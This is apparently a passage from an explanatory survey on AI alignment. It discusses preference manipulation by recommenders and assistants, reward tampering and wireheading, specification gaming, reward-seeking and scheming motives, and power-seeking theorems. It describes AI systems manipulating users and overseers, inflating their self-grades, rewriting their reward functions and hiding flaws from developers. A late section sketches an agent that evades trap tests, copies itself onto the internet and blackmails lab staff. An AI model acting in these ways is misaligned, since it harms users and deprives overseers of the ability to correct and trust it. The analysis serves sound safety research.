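Initial reward protects Bob only if developers record his preferences before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If they first measure them afterward, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content and to convert him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, a term borrowed from discussions of how advanced AI might lock in the values of a whole society.

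The onion soup game shows how lock-in can prevent a harmless discovery. A player who cares about the score and likes only delivering plates wanders into a far corner of the kitchen. They could raise the score with almost no extra effort by carrying an onion to the pot on the way back. But one delivery would make them like onions as much as plates, and they would then deliver fewer plates. A robot that serves their initial preferences therefore has an incentive to keep them away from the onions. Under the real-time objective, the robot had an incentive to block the plates instead.

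A therapy chatbot could do something similar with more serious results. If its developers learned what a user wants while he still endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns, which he might otherwise have come to question himself. Asking him again later might not help, because by then he may want the chatbot to continue.

### Hindsight and ordinary RLHF

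Final reward is more dangerous for Bob than real-time reward, under which converting him takes three steps to become worthwhile. Under final reward, his original objection to the exposure doesn't count. One exposure converts him, and he then rates the exposure at +100, compared with +10 for being left alone.

Carroll and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF resembles this objective because the answer may already have influenced the evaluator who rates it. The resemblance is loose, and they also list RLHF as similar to the one-step objective, since training often covers a single reply. A single reply is less likely to change someone than months of conversation. In either case, though, the rating reflects the person's preferences after reading, even if those differ from the ones they had before.

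Developers could ask evaluators to write down what they want before they read an answer. Those preferences are safer from the answer's influence, but they can't reflect anything the evaluator learns from it. Relying on them would protect an evaluator who doesn't want flattery. But if an evaluator asked for a defense of a false belief and a good answer persuaded them that the belief was false, that answer would be penalized.

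### Removing the incentive without banning the change

Developers could try to make sure that an agent never uses changes in a person to raise its score, instead of choosing the best version of that person. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the world into ordinary and *delicate* parts. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify the right reward for it and easy to harm it by acting on it deliberately. Someone's political beliefs might be an example.

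An ordinary agent counts every effect of its actions on its reward. A *path-specific objective* leaves out the effects that pass through the delicate part. To evaluate an action $a$, the agent estimates

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

where $U$ is the total reward and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part would have developed under a default action $\bar a$. The agent still works out what $a$ does to everything else.

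In a small test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and earns 10 points. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate, so the path-specific agent calculates as though the person will stay where they are, finds that pushing gains nothing, and takes the long path.

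If the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful, because the agent responds to changes without a reason to cause them. But it has no reason to pull the person out either. The same neutrality about preferences would make it a poor teacher or therapist, since it couldn't count an improvement in someone's outlook as a success.

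The default can be what would happen under a trusted policy, a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or its present state. With these choices, the framework covers decoupled approval, counterfactual reward functions and judging with the current reward function. It also has Derek's problem, because an agent that freezes his preferences at their present state will still push him into poetry.

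The missing condition, which Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*, is that side effects on the delicate part must be unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while many influences pull them in different directions.

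Their second experiment shows what happens without stability. A simulated recommender chose from ten types of articles for ten types of users. Users clicked more on topics they liked, and they grew more interested in whatever the system showed them. Path-specific training slowed the change in their preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the change. Even random recommendations caused some change, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated topics that users already liked.

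The method also needs information that developers rarely have. They must decide what is delicate, observe it, and predict how it would have developed. Beyond a single step, they can't estimate the path-specific effect from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. Each of these requirements is hard to meet for a person's beliefs and values.

### Penalizing changes in preference

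In their 2022 work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues put the person's preferences back into the score. They first train a model on records of what a recommender showed people and what those people clicked. The model learns how preferences change, so developers can estimate how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before anyone uses it.

They then reward the recommender for choosing items that three versions of the user would like:

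$$\mathbb{E}\left[v(x_t, p_t^{\text{now}}) + w_1\, v(x_t, p^{\text{start}}) + w_2\, v(x_t, p_t^{\text{random}})\right]$$

Here $v(x_t, p)$ is the value of the chosen item $x_t$ to a user with preferences $p$. The user has preferences $p_t^{\text{now}}$ under the recommender, started with $p^{\text{start}}$, and would have developed $p_t^{\text{random}}$ with random recommendations. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much the last two count. A recommender that changes its users' preferences may score well on the new preferences, but it loses points on the other two sets.

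The experiment's simulated users clicked more predictably when they had certain tastes. The table shows the average total over each interaction, with all three versions weighted equally.

| Who rates the chosen items | One-step, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | One-step, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user as changed by the recommender | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
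| The user at the start | 1.99 | -0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| The user after random recommendations | 2.01 | -1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement from the users it had changed, but those users would have found its choices worthless before it changed them. With the penalty, its choices suited all three versions of the users. The penalized recommenders' higher total across the three versions is unsurprising, since they were trained to raise it. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss in engagement as slight, though it was about 30 percent for the long-horizon recommender. A company that now uses the one-step version would lose only about 8 percent.

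The penalty also worked when the recommender trained entirely on the learned model of users. Its true sum was 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalized recommender trained the same way. The learned model was less reliable at measuring harm. It scored the original long-horizon recommender at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, though it still ranked the penalized version higher.

The researchers set up the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender, and they warn that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. The comparison with random recommendations is also questionable. Ideally, they would ask how someone's tastes would develop if that person could see all the available content and choose freely, and a random feed is only a rough substitute. If a good recommender taught someone to love opera, this penalty would treat the change as a problem, because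 neither their earlier self nor someone shown a random feed would have chosen opera.

### What makes a change legitimate

The cases of Derek, Diana and the opera lover suggest that the right objective depends on what kind of preference change the agent causes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that AI should follow legitimate changes in people's moral preferences and may need to ignore illegitimate ones. For example, a later judgment may deserve more weight if the person reached it after considering all the information. Developers would have to know what caused the change, and they can't learn that from a rating.

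Under one criterion, *later endorsement*, a change was acceptable if the person is glad of it afterward. This works for Diana, who is pleased that someone got her off the couch. It fails for Alice because her contentment is what the assistant's training rewarded. A stricter version would require that she still approve once she knows why the assistant soothed her. That would rule out changes that depend on concealment, but she might approve anyway because she may now care less about what her assistant does to her.

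Under *earlier consent*, a change is legitimate if the person agrees to it beforehand. This protects Bob, who would refuse. But Derek would agree to become a poet, and might even ask the assistant to ignore his later complaints. His consent is sincere and he knows he may be unhappy, but he has never lived the life he is agreeing to. Letting him withdraw his consent at any time would help. The assistant would then have to take the later Derek's word over the earlier Derek's, though, so consent in advance would no longer be what made the change legitimate.

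A third approach is to judge a preference by how it came about. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts by the researcher Nora Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out lock-in, which a rule against manipulation alone would permit. Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something, goes to concerts for weeks and gradually learns to hear it. The other joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, so any difference in legitimacy must come from the process. Ammann tentatively proposes judging legitimacy by how far the person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

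The harder case is someone whose recommender fills their feed with jazz videos until they become obsessed. Nobody coerced them, and they could have closed the app. But they didn't set out to learn about jazz, and the company chose what they saw to serve its own interest in their attention. Ammann regards this as partly legitimate and partly not, and accepts that self-determination alone won't settle every case. It can still guide design. A feed that shows people how their interests have changed and lets them reset their recommendations gives them more control over how those interests develop, whatever they end up liking.

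The philosopher Jon Elster drew attention to *adaptive preferences*, which adjust to what a person can get. His example was the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The robot that blocks the plates in the onion soup game produces such a preference. Each onion delivery closes half the gap between the player's liking for onions and its maximum. A player who began with no liking for onions is therefore at three-quarters of the maximum after two deliveries, and likes that job three times as much as delivering plates. If the robot then steps aside, the player may well stay with the onions, in which case checking whether the new preference survives once the old option returns would clear the robot of wrongdoing.

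But adapting to limits is often sensible. Someone with a bad knee who learns to prefer swimming to running loses nothing by the change. The complaint against the robot is that it created the limit itself, because a player who likes onions would give it a higher score. Elster's idea is most useful here as a reason to ask who narrowed the person's options.

The last approach counts the preferences of several versions of the person. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* describes someone deciding whether to become a parent, who expects their values to change if they have a child. They could judge by their present values or by those they will have when living with the result. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes using a weighted average of what the person values at different times.

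Whether Bob is converted depends on how much weight each version of him gets. At each step, natural Bob prefers no conspiracy content by 110 points, and influenced Bob prefers the content by 200, so natural Bob needs about 65 percent of the weight to prevent the conversion. If each version were weighted by how long it lasts, the system could convert Bob early and give influenced Bob enough weight to prevail. Fixing the weights in advance avoids that, but Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so any weights that protect Bob also keep her on the couch. Treating Bob and Diana differently requires giving influenced Bob less weight because of how he came to exist, and that requires a separate account of which preference changes are legitimate.

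### Protecting agency instead of preferences

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) proposes making people's long-term agency a goal in its own right, separate from giving them what they want. The paper defines agency as the capacity to control one's own future, which requires the ability to predict the results of one's actions and to change things in the world. An assistant could fail this standard by making Alice unable to manage her diet without it, even if she was delighted with every meal.

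One paper argues that an AI system that tries to fulfill people's intentions will tend to change those intentions, because changing them eventually becomes the easiest solution. Asking people whether they feel in control is no safeguard, since that feeling can be wrong and others can manipulate it. In the paper's simulations, AI systems made honest recommendations without coercing anyone, but people's values still changed drastically, even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The paper tentatively suggests building in fixed limits on how far AI can influence values.

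Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal to protect agency doesn't solve the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and that evaluating everyone's future agency is computationally intractable. They also consider the objection that protecting agency would slow AI progress and is unrealistic.

Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to do more of the evaluating, because people may not be able to foresee how a powerful system will affect them. This creates a further difficulty, since the system would then make another judgment about Alice's interests that she can't easily check. The standard also doesn't settle her original case, in which she asked her assistant to refuse any later request for fast food. If it refuses, she loses a choice today, and if it agrees, she loses the ability to make commitments that hold. Both are forms of control over her own life, so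 someone still has to decide whether to protect the control of her earlier self or her present one.

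## Whether manipulating people is a kind of wireheading

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* describes a reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box as a precise match for Olds's rats, because its action, like theirs, raises its own reward signal. Alice's assistant also has a reward signal if its developers train it on her ratings. The comparison is looser for agents that receive no reward signal, such as an agent in an assistance game, which never sees its reward.

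If the assistant soothes Alice until she gives it five stars, it has influenced the person who provides its reward signal. Whether this is wireheading depends largely on whether Alice counts as part of the reward mechanism.

### The easy problem and the hard problem

The strongest reason to count manipulating people as wireheading comes from Demski. His *Stable Pointers to Value II* divides wireheading into an easy and a hard problem. In the easy problem, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent predicts the reward it will receive, so it has an incentive to hack the system that supplies the reward. This incentive disappears if the agent judges its plans with its current reward function. The hard problem arises when the agent is supposed to satisfy a person, because it can also succeed by making her easy to satisfy.

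Both problems involve a confusion between what philosophers call using an expression and mentioning it. "Paris is in France" uses the name, while "'Paris' has five letters" mentions it. An agent that maximizes "whatever the reward module outputs" only mentions the module's function, so it can succeed by installing a module that always outputs the maximum. An agent that scores possible plans with its current function uses that function. If the function counts diamonds, a future with a new module and no diamonds gets a low score.

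"What Alice wants" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean the things she actually wants, such as healthy meals, or whatever she wants when someone checks, which the assistant can change. Developers intend the first meaning, but they can't copy Alice into a planner as they can a reward function, so they have to use a substitute, such as her next rating or a model of her. The agent may then find an easier way to satisfy the substitute than giving Alice what she wants. On this account, manipulating a person is the same error as tampering with a reward module, except that it is harder to fix.

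An agent can face the hard problem without any real people to manipulate. Suppose its goal is to do what an imaginary society would decide after ideal deliberation. It can't simulate the whole society, so it has to reason about what the members would decide. If they would build a simulation containing a copy of the agent, and the copy could take control of their deliberations, the agent might conclude that its choices affect what they decide. It could then steer them toward wishes that are easy to fulfill. One possible fix is for the agent to ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its goal, much as some agents in the grid of rocks and diamonds ignore coming changes to their reward function.

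The 2019 version of the paper by Everitt and colleagues divides reward tampering into tampering with the reward function, with the feedback that trains it, and with its input. Tampering with the function corresponds to Demski's easy problem, and tampering with the feedback corresponds to his hard problem. Tampering with the input, as when the agent tapes pictures of diamonds to its lens, fits neither. If the present reward function counts the diamonds in view, it counts the pictures too, so judging with that function doesn't help. But one could also divide input tampering into an easy version, where the agent's model of the world is good enough to recognize the pictures as fake, and a hard version, where nobody can guarantee that.

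Everitt and colleagues also describe all reward tampering as an agent changing its objective to match reality, rather than changing reality to match its objective as it normally would. Bob's conversion fits this description well, because the system keeps serving conspiracy theories and changes Bob until he rates them highly. The remedies also overlap, since counterfactual reward functions are a remedy for feedback tampering in the 2019 version and for tampering with the reward function in the 2021 version.

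### Wireheading without a person

The self-grading experiment by Africa and Ting makes a useful comparison because no person is involved. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B not only to summarize news articles but also to do single-digit arithmetic and to decide whether film reviews were positive. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

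| Condition | Does the model grade its answer? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Inflation is the average grade minus the average accuracy. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompt, so any extra inflation in Selfgrade came from the grade's effect on the reward. In Selfgrade, inflation was about 0.20 on film reviews, far lower than on summaries. In Honest, it was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suspect that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because honest work on them is less certain to be rewarded.

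They also prove that wireheading is the best policy when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent can always take a tampering action that gives a reward of 1, and honest work gives at most some amount $r$ below 1. Each step of honest work then loses the agent at least $1-r$ compared with tampering. The agent can't make up the loss later, because always tampering already gives the maximum reward at every step. For example, if honest work gives at most 0.2, the agent loses at least 0.8 on each honest step, however little it cares about the future.

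A self-grading model easily meets these assumptions because it can always give itself full marks. Manipulating a person is usually less reliable. No action guarantees five stars from Alice, and converting Bob lowers the score at first and raises it only from the third step on. Giving Alice a false summary of her meals is closer to self-grading, because it raises her rating immediately if she believes it.

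The experiment also shows that an agent can tamper and still do some of the task. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but got 75 percent of the answers right. Llama mostly stopped doing the task.

In Africa and Ting's formal model, an action is "task-focused" if it affects the observed reward only by changing the state of the world, and wireheading if it changes the measurement directly. When an agent grades itself, the measurement is easy to identify. With Alice, the modeler can consistently treat her state of mind either as part of the world, which makes soothing her task-focused, or as part of the measuring instrument, which makes it wireheading.

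Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reward functions. They say that an ordinary Markov decision process doesn't show whether an agent has tampered with its reward function, because someone first has to interpret part of the environment as that function. In their grid, they designate two tiles as the reward parameters. For a therapy chatbot, someone would have to decide which parts of a patient's mind the chatbot is supposed to treat and which parts are supposed to judge the treatment.

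### How far the analogy holds

The table compares an altered reward program with the three ways of influencing a person, using four features of wireheading.

| Feature | Altered reward program | Changed beliefs | Forced verdict | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator lies on the causal path from action to score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The score rises without the task being done | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on whose standard defines the task |
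| Judging with the current evaluator removes the incentive | Yes | Only if she judges the deception itself | Only if the agent goes by her views and not her stated rating | Yes |
| Something independent fixes what was intended | The designers' intention | The facts about the work | Her unchanged wishes | Disputed |

An agent that affects its score through Alice isn't necessarily wireheading, because honest work also affects the score through her. She gives a good salad stars only after tasting it. The suspicious cases are those in which the agent raises the rating by some means other than the work.

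Forced verdicts look the most like wireheading. When Alice gives five stars to protect her prescription refills, the rating doesn't depend on her opinion of the meals, and the assistant might as well have pressed the button itself. But judging with the current evaluator works less well for Alice than for a program. A copy of a program gives the same scores as the original, but an agent can learn Alice's views from her ratings only if she gives them freely. If she is already afraid, the agent could correctly predict that she would give five stars, when it needs to predict what she would say without the threat.

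Changed beliefs raise a different problem, the one that kept input tampering out of Demski's division. Suppose the assistant uses Alice's present standards to predict how she would rate next week's summary. A false summary will still do well, because it appeals to those standards. The incentive to deceive her disappears only if she judges the plan to send the summary, knowing that the summary is false.

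The last feature is hard to establish even for simple cases. In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Armstrong (2019) imagines an AI whose only reward comes from a person who presses a button when it seems to behave well. The AI tricks the person into pressing it. If the developers invited this person to test the AI, this is clearly wireheading. But if the person is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, the same program is carrying out their wishes by doing the same thing. Armstrong concludes that wireheading is not a natural category and exists only relative to an intended goal.

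His example implies that the threat about Alice's prescriptions might not be wireheading. If the company behind her assistant wants five-star reviews and doesn't care how it gets them, the threat does what the company intended, although Alice's complaint is the same either way. Wireheading is a failure to do what someone intended, and that person may not be the one the agent manipulated. If Alice is treated as the overseer, threats and false summaries do count as wireheading, because her own wishes then define the task and they haven't changed.

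The analogy with wireheading doesn't solve the problem for changed preferences. If the task was to serve the wishes Alice had when she first used the assistant, soothing her until she prefers burgers is wireheading, because it raises the score and leaves the task undone. If the task was to serve whatever she comes to want, the assistant has succeeded. The same choice of task separates Bob's recommender from Diana's trainer. Calling preference tampering wireheading therefore assumes an answer to which version of the person should count. The analogy needs no such assumption for changed beliefs and forced verdicts, and seems sound there.

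### Specification gaming as the wider category

Wireheading also has no sharp boundary with other failures. Suppose an AI that controls the weather is told to raise air pressure, as measured by the world's barometers. It could take over the barometers and set them to show high pressure, or build a small dome around each one and pump in air. Both look like wireheading. It could also fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which would be a disaster but would actually raise the pressure. If the domes grew and merged until one enclosed the planet, the AI would at some point stop faking the measurement and start doing what it was told, but no particular size would mark the change.

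One possible test for wireheading is whether the agent takes over a measurement channel much narrower than what it is meant to measure. Threatening Alice to get five stars is wireheading by this test, because a rating is much narrower than how well her life is going. Months of influence that change her tastes, friendships and idea of a good life are a less clear case, like the planet-sized dome, because the agent has altered much of what the rating was supposed to measure.

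A rival view puts all these cases into the larger category of *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the letter of an objective in a way its designers didn't intend. Steven Byrnes takes this view in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, which concerns a hypothetical AI that learns somewhat as a brain does. He treats specification gaming and reward hacking as the same thing, and wireheading as a special case of it. In his example, an AI rewarded for positive human feedback kidnaps people's families to get it, which is a forced verdict.

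Byrnes thinks of training as sculpting an agent's desires to match its reward more and more closely. Because the reward has flaws, desires that match it closely enough include those flaws, which leads to specification gaming. He contrasts this with *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent's desires go wrong because training failed to update them. Alice's assistant is gaming its specification if it comes to prefer soothing because she rates it highly. Its goal has misgeneralized if it learned early on to soothe people and, because nobody updates it, keeps doing so after their ratings fall. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also classes sycophancy as a well-documented form of specification gaming in deployed models.

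Researchers don't agree on what to call these behaviors. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking, then lists it as one of six categories of reward hacking, with reward tampering and wireheading as two of the others. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues counted input tampering as reward tampering and distinguished all tampering from gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the objective without changing it. By 2021, they described input tampering as a kind of gaming.

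An objective that rewards converting Bob is badly specified, so the wider category is accurate, but it doesn't help much in choosing a remedy. Judging with the current evaluator stops an agent from gaining by changing its reward function, but it doesn't stop a vacuum robot from cleaning up the same dirt twice when its unaltered reward function rewards that. Probably no remedy works for all wireheading and nothing else, so the wireheading label doesn't help much either. Finer distinctions do lead to remedies, such as whether the agent altered the standard or the evidence the standard is applied to.

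Limited evidence suggests that models can move from one kind of failure to another. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that became progressively easier to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function, which their training had never included. They did so in less than 1 percent of cases, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate the behavior. According to the review, such a curriculum may not arise naturally.

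### Whether trained agents aim at reward

Describing an agent as wireheading suggests that it wants a high reward. Some researchers object that reinforcement learning needn't produce such agents, because training uses reward to strengthen whatever internal processes led to it. A model rewarded for collecting diamonds might come to care about diamonds but not about reward. On this view, skillful RLHF could give a model good values directly, and designs that protect the reward signal guard against a desire the model may not have.

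One reply to this accepts that it isn't true by definition that agents seek reward, but argues that feedback can't rule out agents that do. Suppose one version of Alice's assistant pursues her health and another pursues her ratings. If the two are equally competent but behave differently, the ratings will favor the one that pursues ratings. Feedback can't penalize a model for tracking the process that produces the feedback, just as more labels couldn't rule out the wrong hypothesis about bridge-building.

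The objectors answer that the order of training matters. An agent might come to care about diamonds before it learns that a training process exists. By then its behavior already earns plenty of reward, so later training has little to change. The agent might also protect its values deliberately. Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, so smoking has never changed what he wants. He points out that an AI could use the same strategy to keep its bad desires from being corrected.

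Order may not matter this much. Large neural networks may behave as though all the hypotheses were present from the start, so which evidence arrives first would make little difference. This claim is tentative and may fit language models better than other systems trained by reinforcement learning. Byrnes worries more specifically that an AI may learn the bad value first. He doubts that "don't be misleading" is simpler to learn than "don't get caught being misleading", because both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects an AI to learn the second rule earlier, because people get annoyed as soon as they catch it misleading them.

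Even if the objectors are right about what agents want, developers still have to decide what to train against. They might give a model low reward whenever it interferes with its reward circuitry and assume that this deals with wireheading. If they haven't recognized that the overseer is part of that circuitry, the training won't include cases of manipulating her.

The objection also doesn't change how to classify what an agent has already done. Africa and Ting's models inflated their grades because training strengthened high grades, whether or not the models wanted anything. What the agent wants matters more for predicting its behavior in new situations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, by an AI safety organization, describes several motives that training could favor about equally. It defines *fitness-seekers* as AIs that pursue their own selection by training, or something that leads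 closely to it:

- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants high reward for the current episode, meaning the set of actions that share a reward.
- A *return-on-the-action seeker* wants training to reinforce its present action and doesn't care about the others.
- A *deployment influence seeker* wants to shape how the AI behaves once developers put it to work, even if that costs it reward.

Redwood Research distinguishes these from schemers, which seek selection as a means to another goal, and from "kludges", collections of narrower drives that happen to score well together. Any of them might flatter Alice during training. The reward-on-the-episode seeker is the most like Olds's rats. The influence seeker might flatter her just as much, but it wouldn't press the lever if doing so would get the AI replaced.

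The appendix to *Fitness-Seekers* adds two motives that are even closer to Alice's case. One AI sees itself as a helpful assistant but has come to believe that users want whatever gets rewarded. Another wants above all for things to look good to its developers, so that they never notice anything they would want to fix. Since this second AI isn't seeking reward, it would tamper with its developers' judgment even if its reward were completely secure.

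## Whether it is power-seeking or a separate kind of failure

An AI that hides its flaws so that nobody fixes them is protecting its own position, whether or not it cares about reward. That sounds more like power-seeking than wireheading. Whether all manipulation of overseers counts as power-seeking depends on what we mean by power.

### Two definitions of power

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith loosely defines power as the type of thing that helps many different agents pursue many different objectives in a given environment. Money, computing resources and staying switched on all qualify. He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, because an agent with more options is more likely to have one it likes. He worries about systems that, because of a problem with their objectives, actively try to gain or keep power in ways their designers didn't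 intend.

One of his examples is an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated environment with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded them only for seeing or staying unseen, yet both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked up the ramps, which they had no obvious use for, because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defenses.

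Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn the idea into a measurement. They ask how well an agent could do from a given state $s$, on average, if its goal were drawn at random:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

$R$ is a reward function drawn from a range of possible goals, and $V^*_R$ is the most total reward the agent could collect under $R$ starting from $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$ because the agent can't control the state it is already in. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

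Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A permanently switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average reward for that state. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards. With $n$ such states to choose from, its POWER is $n/(n+1)$.

The result depends on the range of goals. If the only possible goal were to be off, the off state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a claim about "most" goals, and they define "most" by rearranging a goal's rewards among the states. If one state offers every option that a second state does, and more, then for any goal, at least as many rearrangements give the first state more power than the second as give it less.

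Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a simple example based on Pac-Man. The player can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Two of them make death the best outcome, and the other four make it best to stay alive.

The result also extends to agents that don't choose perfectly. It requires the agent to be *retargetable*, meaning that a change to its settings, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to the other. An agent that walks into the ghost whatever its settings isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it. People want general-purpose agents that they can direct to many tasks, so an assistant that takes its goal from its user is likely to be retargetable.

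### What the theorems leave open

These results count possible goals but don't measure how likely a real agent is to have any of them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the results assume almost nothing about the people who design the agent. They describe what might happen if nobody used any judgment, but the interesting question is what happens given the choices designers will actually make.

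In his 2026 paper, Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at -100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber. If he could also commit blackmail or murder, far more rearrangements of these values would favor crime. But the number of possible crimes did not make him more likely to grow up a criminal, and he thinks the same applies to an intelligent agent with reasonable, if imperfect, training.

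Another of his objections concerns shutdown. Suppose developers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor going there. Either agents would go, in which case developers have an easy way to make them harmless, or they would notice that all those states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

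*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* partly defends the idea that power is useful for most goals, but it also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. This limits what the idea can predict. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and an assistant with one user is far from that position. A contented Alice would make some things easier for the assistant and others harder, and so would a well-informed Alice.

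Most of this criticism is about whether agents will seek power, particularly enough to disempower humanity. It is a weaker objection to the definitions, which can still help classify what an agent does to its overseer.

### Control over the people who can say no

Alice can switch her assistant off, replace it, or complain to its developers until they retrain it, and each of these would take options away from the assistant. If it shapes her wishes so that she never wants to do any of them, it keeps those options as surely as if it had disabled the off switch. The assistant has reason to control her ability to object only because she could use it against the assistant, just as the hiders had reason to control the ramp only because the seekers could use it against them.

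Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include several kinds of manipulation. An AI might lie to people about its goals, manipulate their attempts to monitor or retrain it, or increase their reliance on it.

Manipulation can also count as power-seeking under the formal measure. Suppose the assistant can serve Alice either of two dinners, but if it keeps talking about salt, there is a 50 percent chance that she will switch it off for good. Its expected POWER if it keeps talking about salt is halfway between 1/2 and 2/3, or about 0.58. If soothing her removes the risk and changes nothing else, its POWER is 2/3. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. By that standard, soothing Alice seeks power, even if the assistant only wanted a five-star rating.

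Carlsmith's definition wouldn't count the manipulation as power-seeking unless the assistant was making some effort to stay switched on. The formal measure depends only on where an action leads, so it also counts a lot of good behavior as power-seeking. For example, an assistant that cooks well also makes Alice less likely to switch it off. Separating the manipulator from the good cook requires adding Carlsmith's conditions that the designers didn't intend the behavior and that it comes from a flawed objective.

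### Rewards that depend only on outward behavior

Another argument for treating manipulation as power-seeking is that, under most reward functions, agents learn over time to avoid getting caught lying rather than to avoid lying. These reward functions, including those in RLHF, depend only on what the agent says and does and what happens in the world, so they can't distinguish an agent that avoids lying from one that avoids getting caught. Because overseers sometimes miss lies, training consistently punishes only the lies they catch.

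According to this argument, the agent will end up *scheming*, or pretending to be cooperative while looking for opportunities to behave very badly. There would be no sharp break along the way, because flattery blurs into manipulation and then into mind control, and failing to mention something trivial blurs into covering one's tracks.

In the most extreme case, the agent would want to get a copy of itself onto the internet, because a rich and powerful ally could help it earn almost any reward. The copy could pay for experiments or hire ghostwriters for a scientific paper. If the agent wanted only a high reward signal, the copy could blackmail the laboratory's staff into setting the signal to its maximum. That plan would combine coercion, wireheading and power-seeking.

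Developers might set traps in which the agent seems to have a chance to break the rules unobserved, and punish it for taking the bait. The argument's reply is that such an agent would be like a prisoner who has been punished for several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, he will leave, because punishment taught him which escapes fail but didn't make him want to get out any less.

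The argument is mainly about hypothetical AI that learns somewhat like a brain, but it is meant to apply to language models too if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning. It rests on reasoning about incentives, and reinforcement learning often fails to find the most effective strategy. One critic argues that training rewards only a short stretch of behavior, so a plot that succeeds later gets no reward, and that one-step approval of the kind MONA uses should shorten the stretch further. The reply is that people can plan much further ahead than the period over which they have ever been rewarded, as when a ten-year-old pursues a thirty-year career plan. The critic also says that AI monitors don't have to catch everything, as long as the agent can't systematically exploit what they miss.

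If the argument is right, Alice's flattering assistant is at an early stage of becoming power-seeking. But flattery and power-seeking can still be different failures, and not every assistant that flatters will go on to seek power. Redwood Research warns that developers who train away the easily noticed reward-seekers may be left with influence-seekers or schemers, which might try to disempower people once they are capable enough. It considers return-on-the-action seekers less likely than reward-seekers to attempt a takeover, because they care about only a single action, though the two typically behave the same. Two assistants could therefore flatter Alice in the same words even if only one of them had a reason to seek power.

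### Manipulation without ambition

In a later essay, Carlsmith lists the conditions an AI must meet before it seeks power in the dangerous way he has in mind. It must make plans, carry them out, and consider plans that involve gaining power. It must also care about the consequences of its actions over a period long enough to gain the power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.

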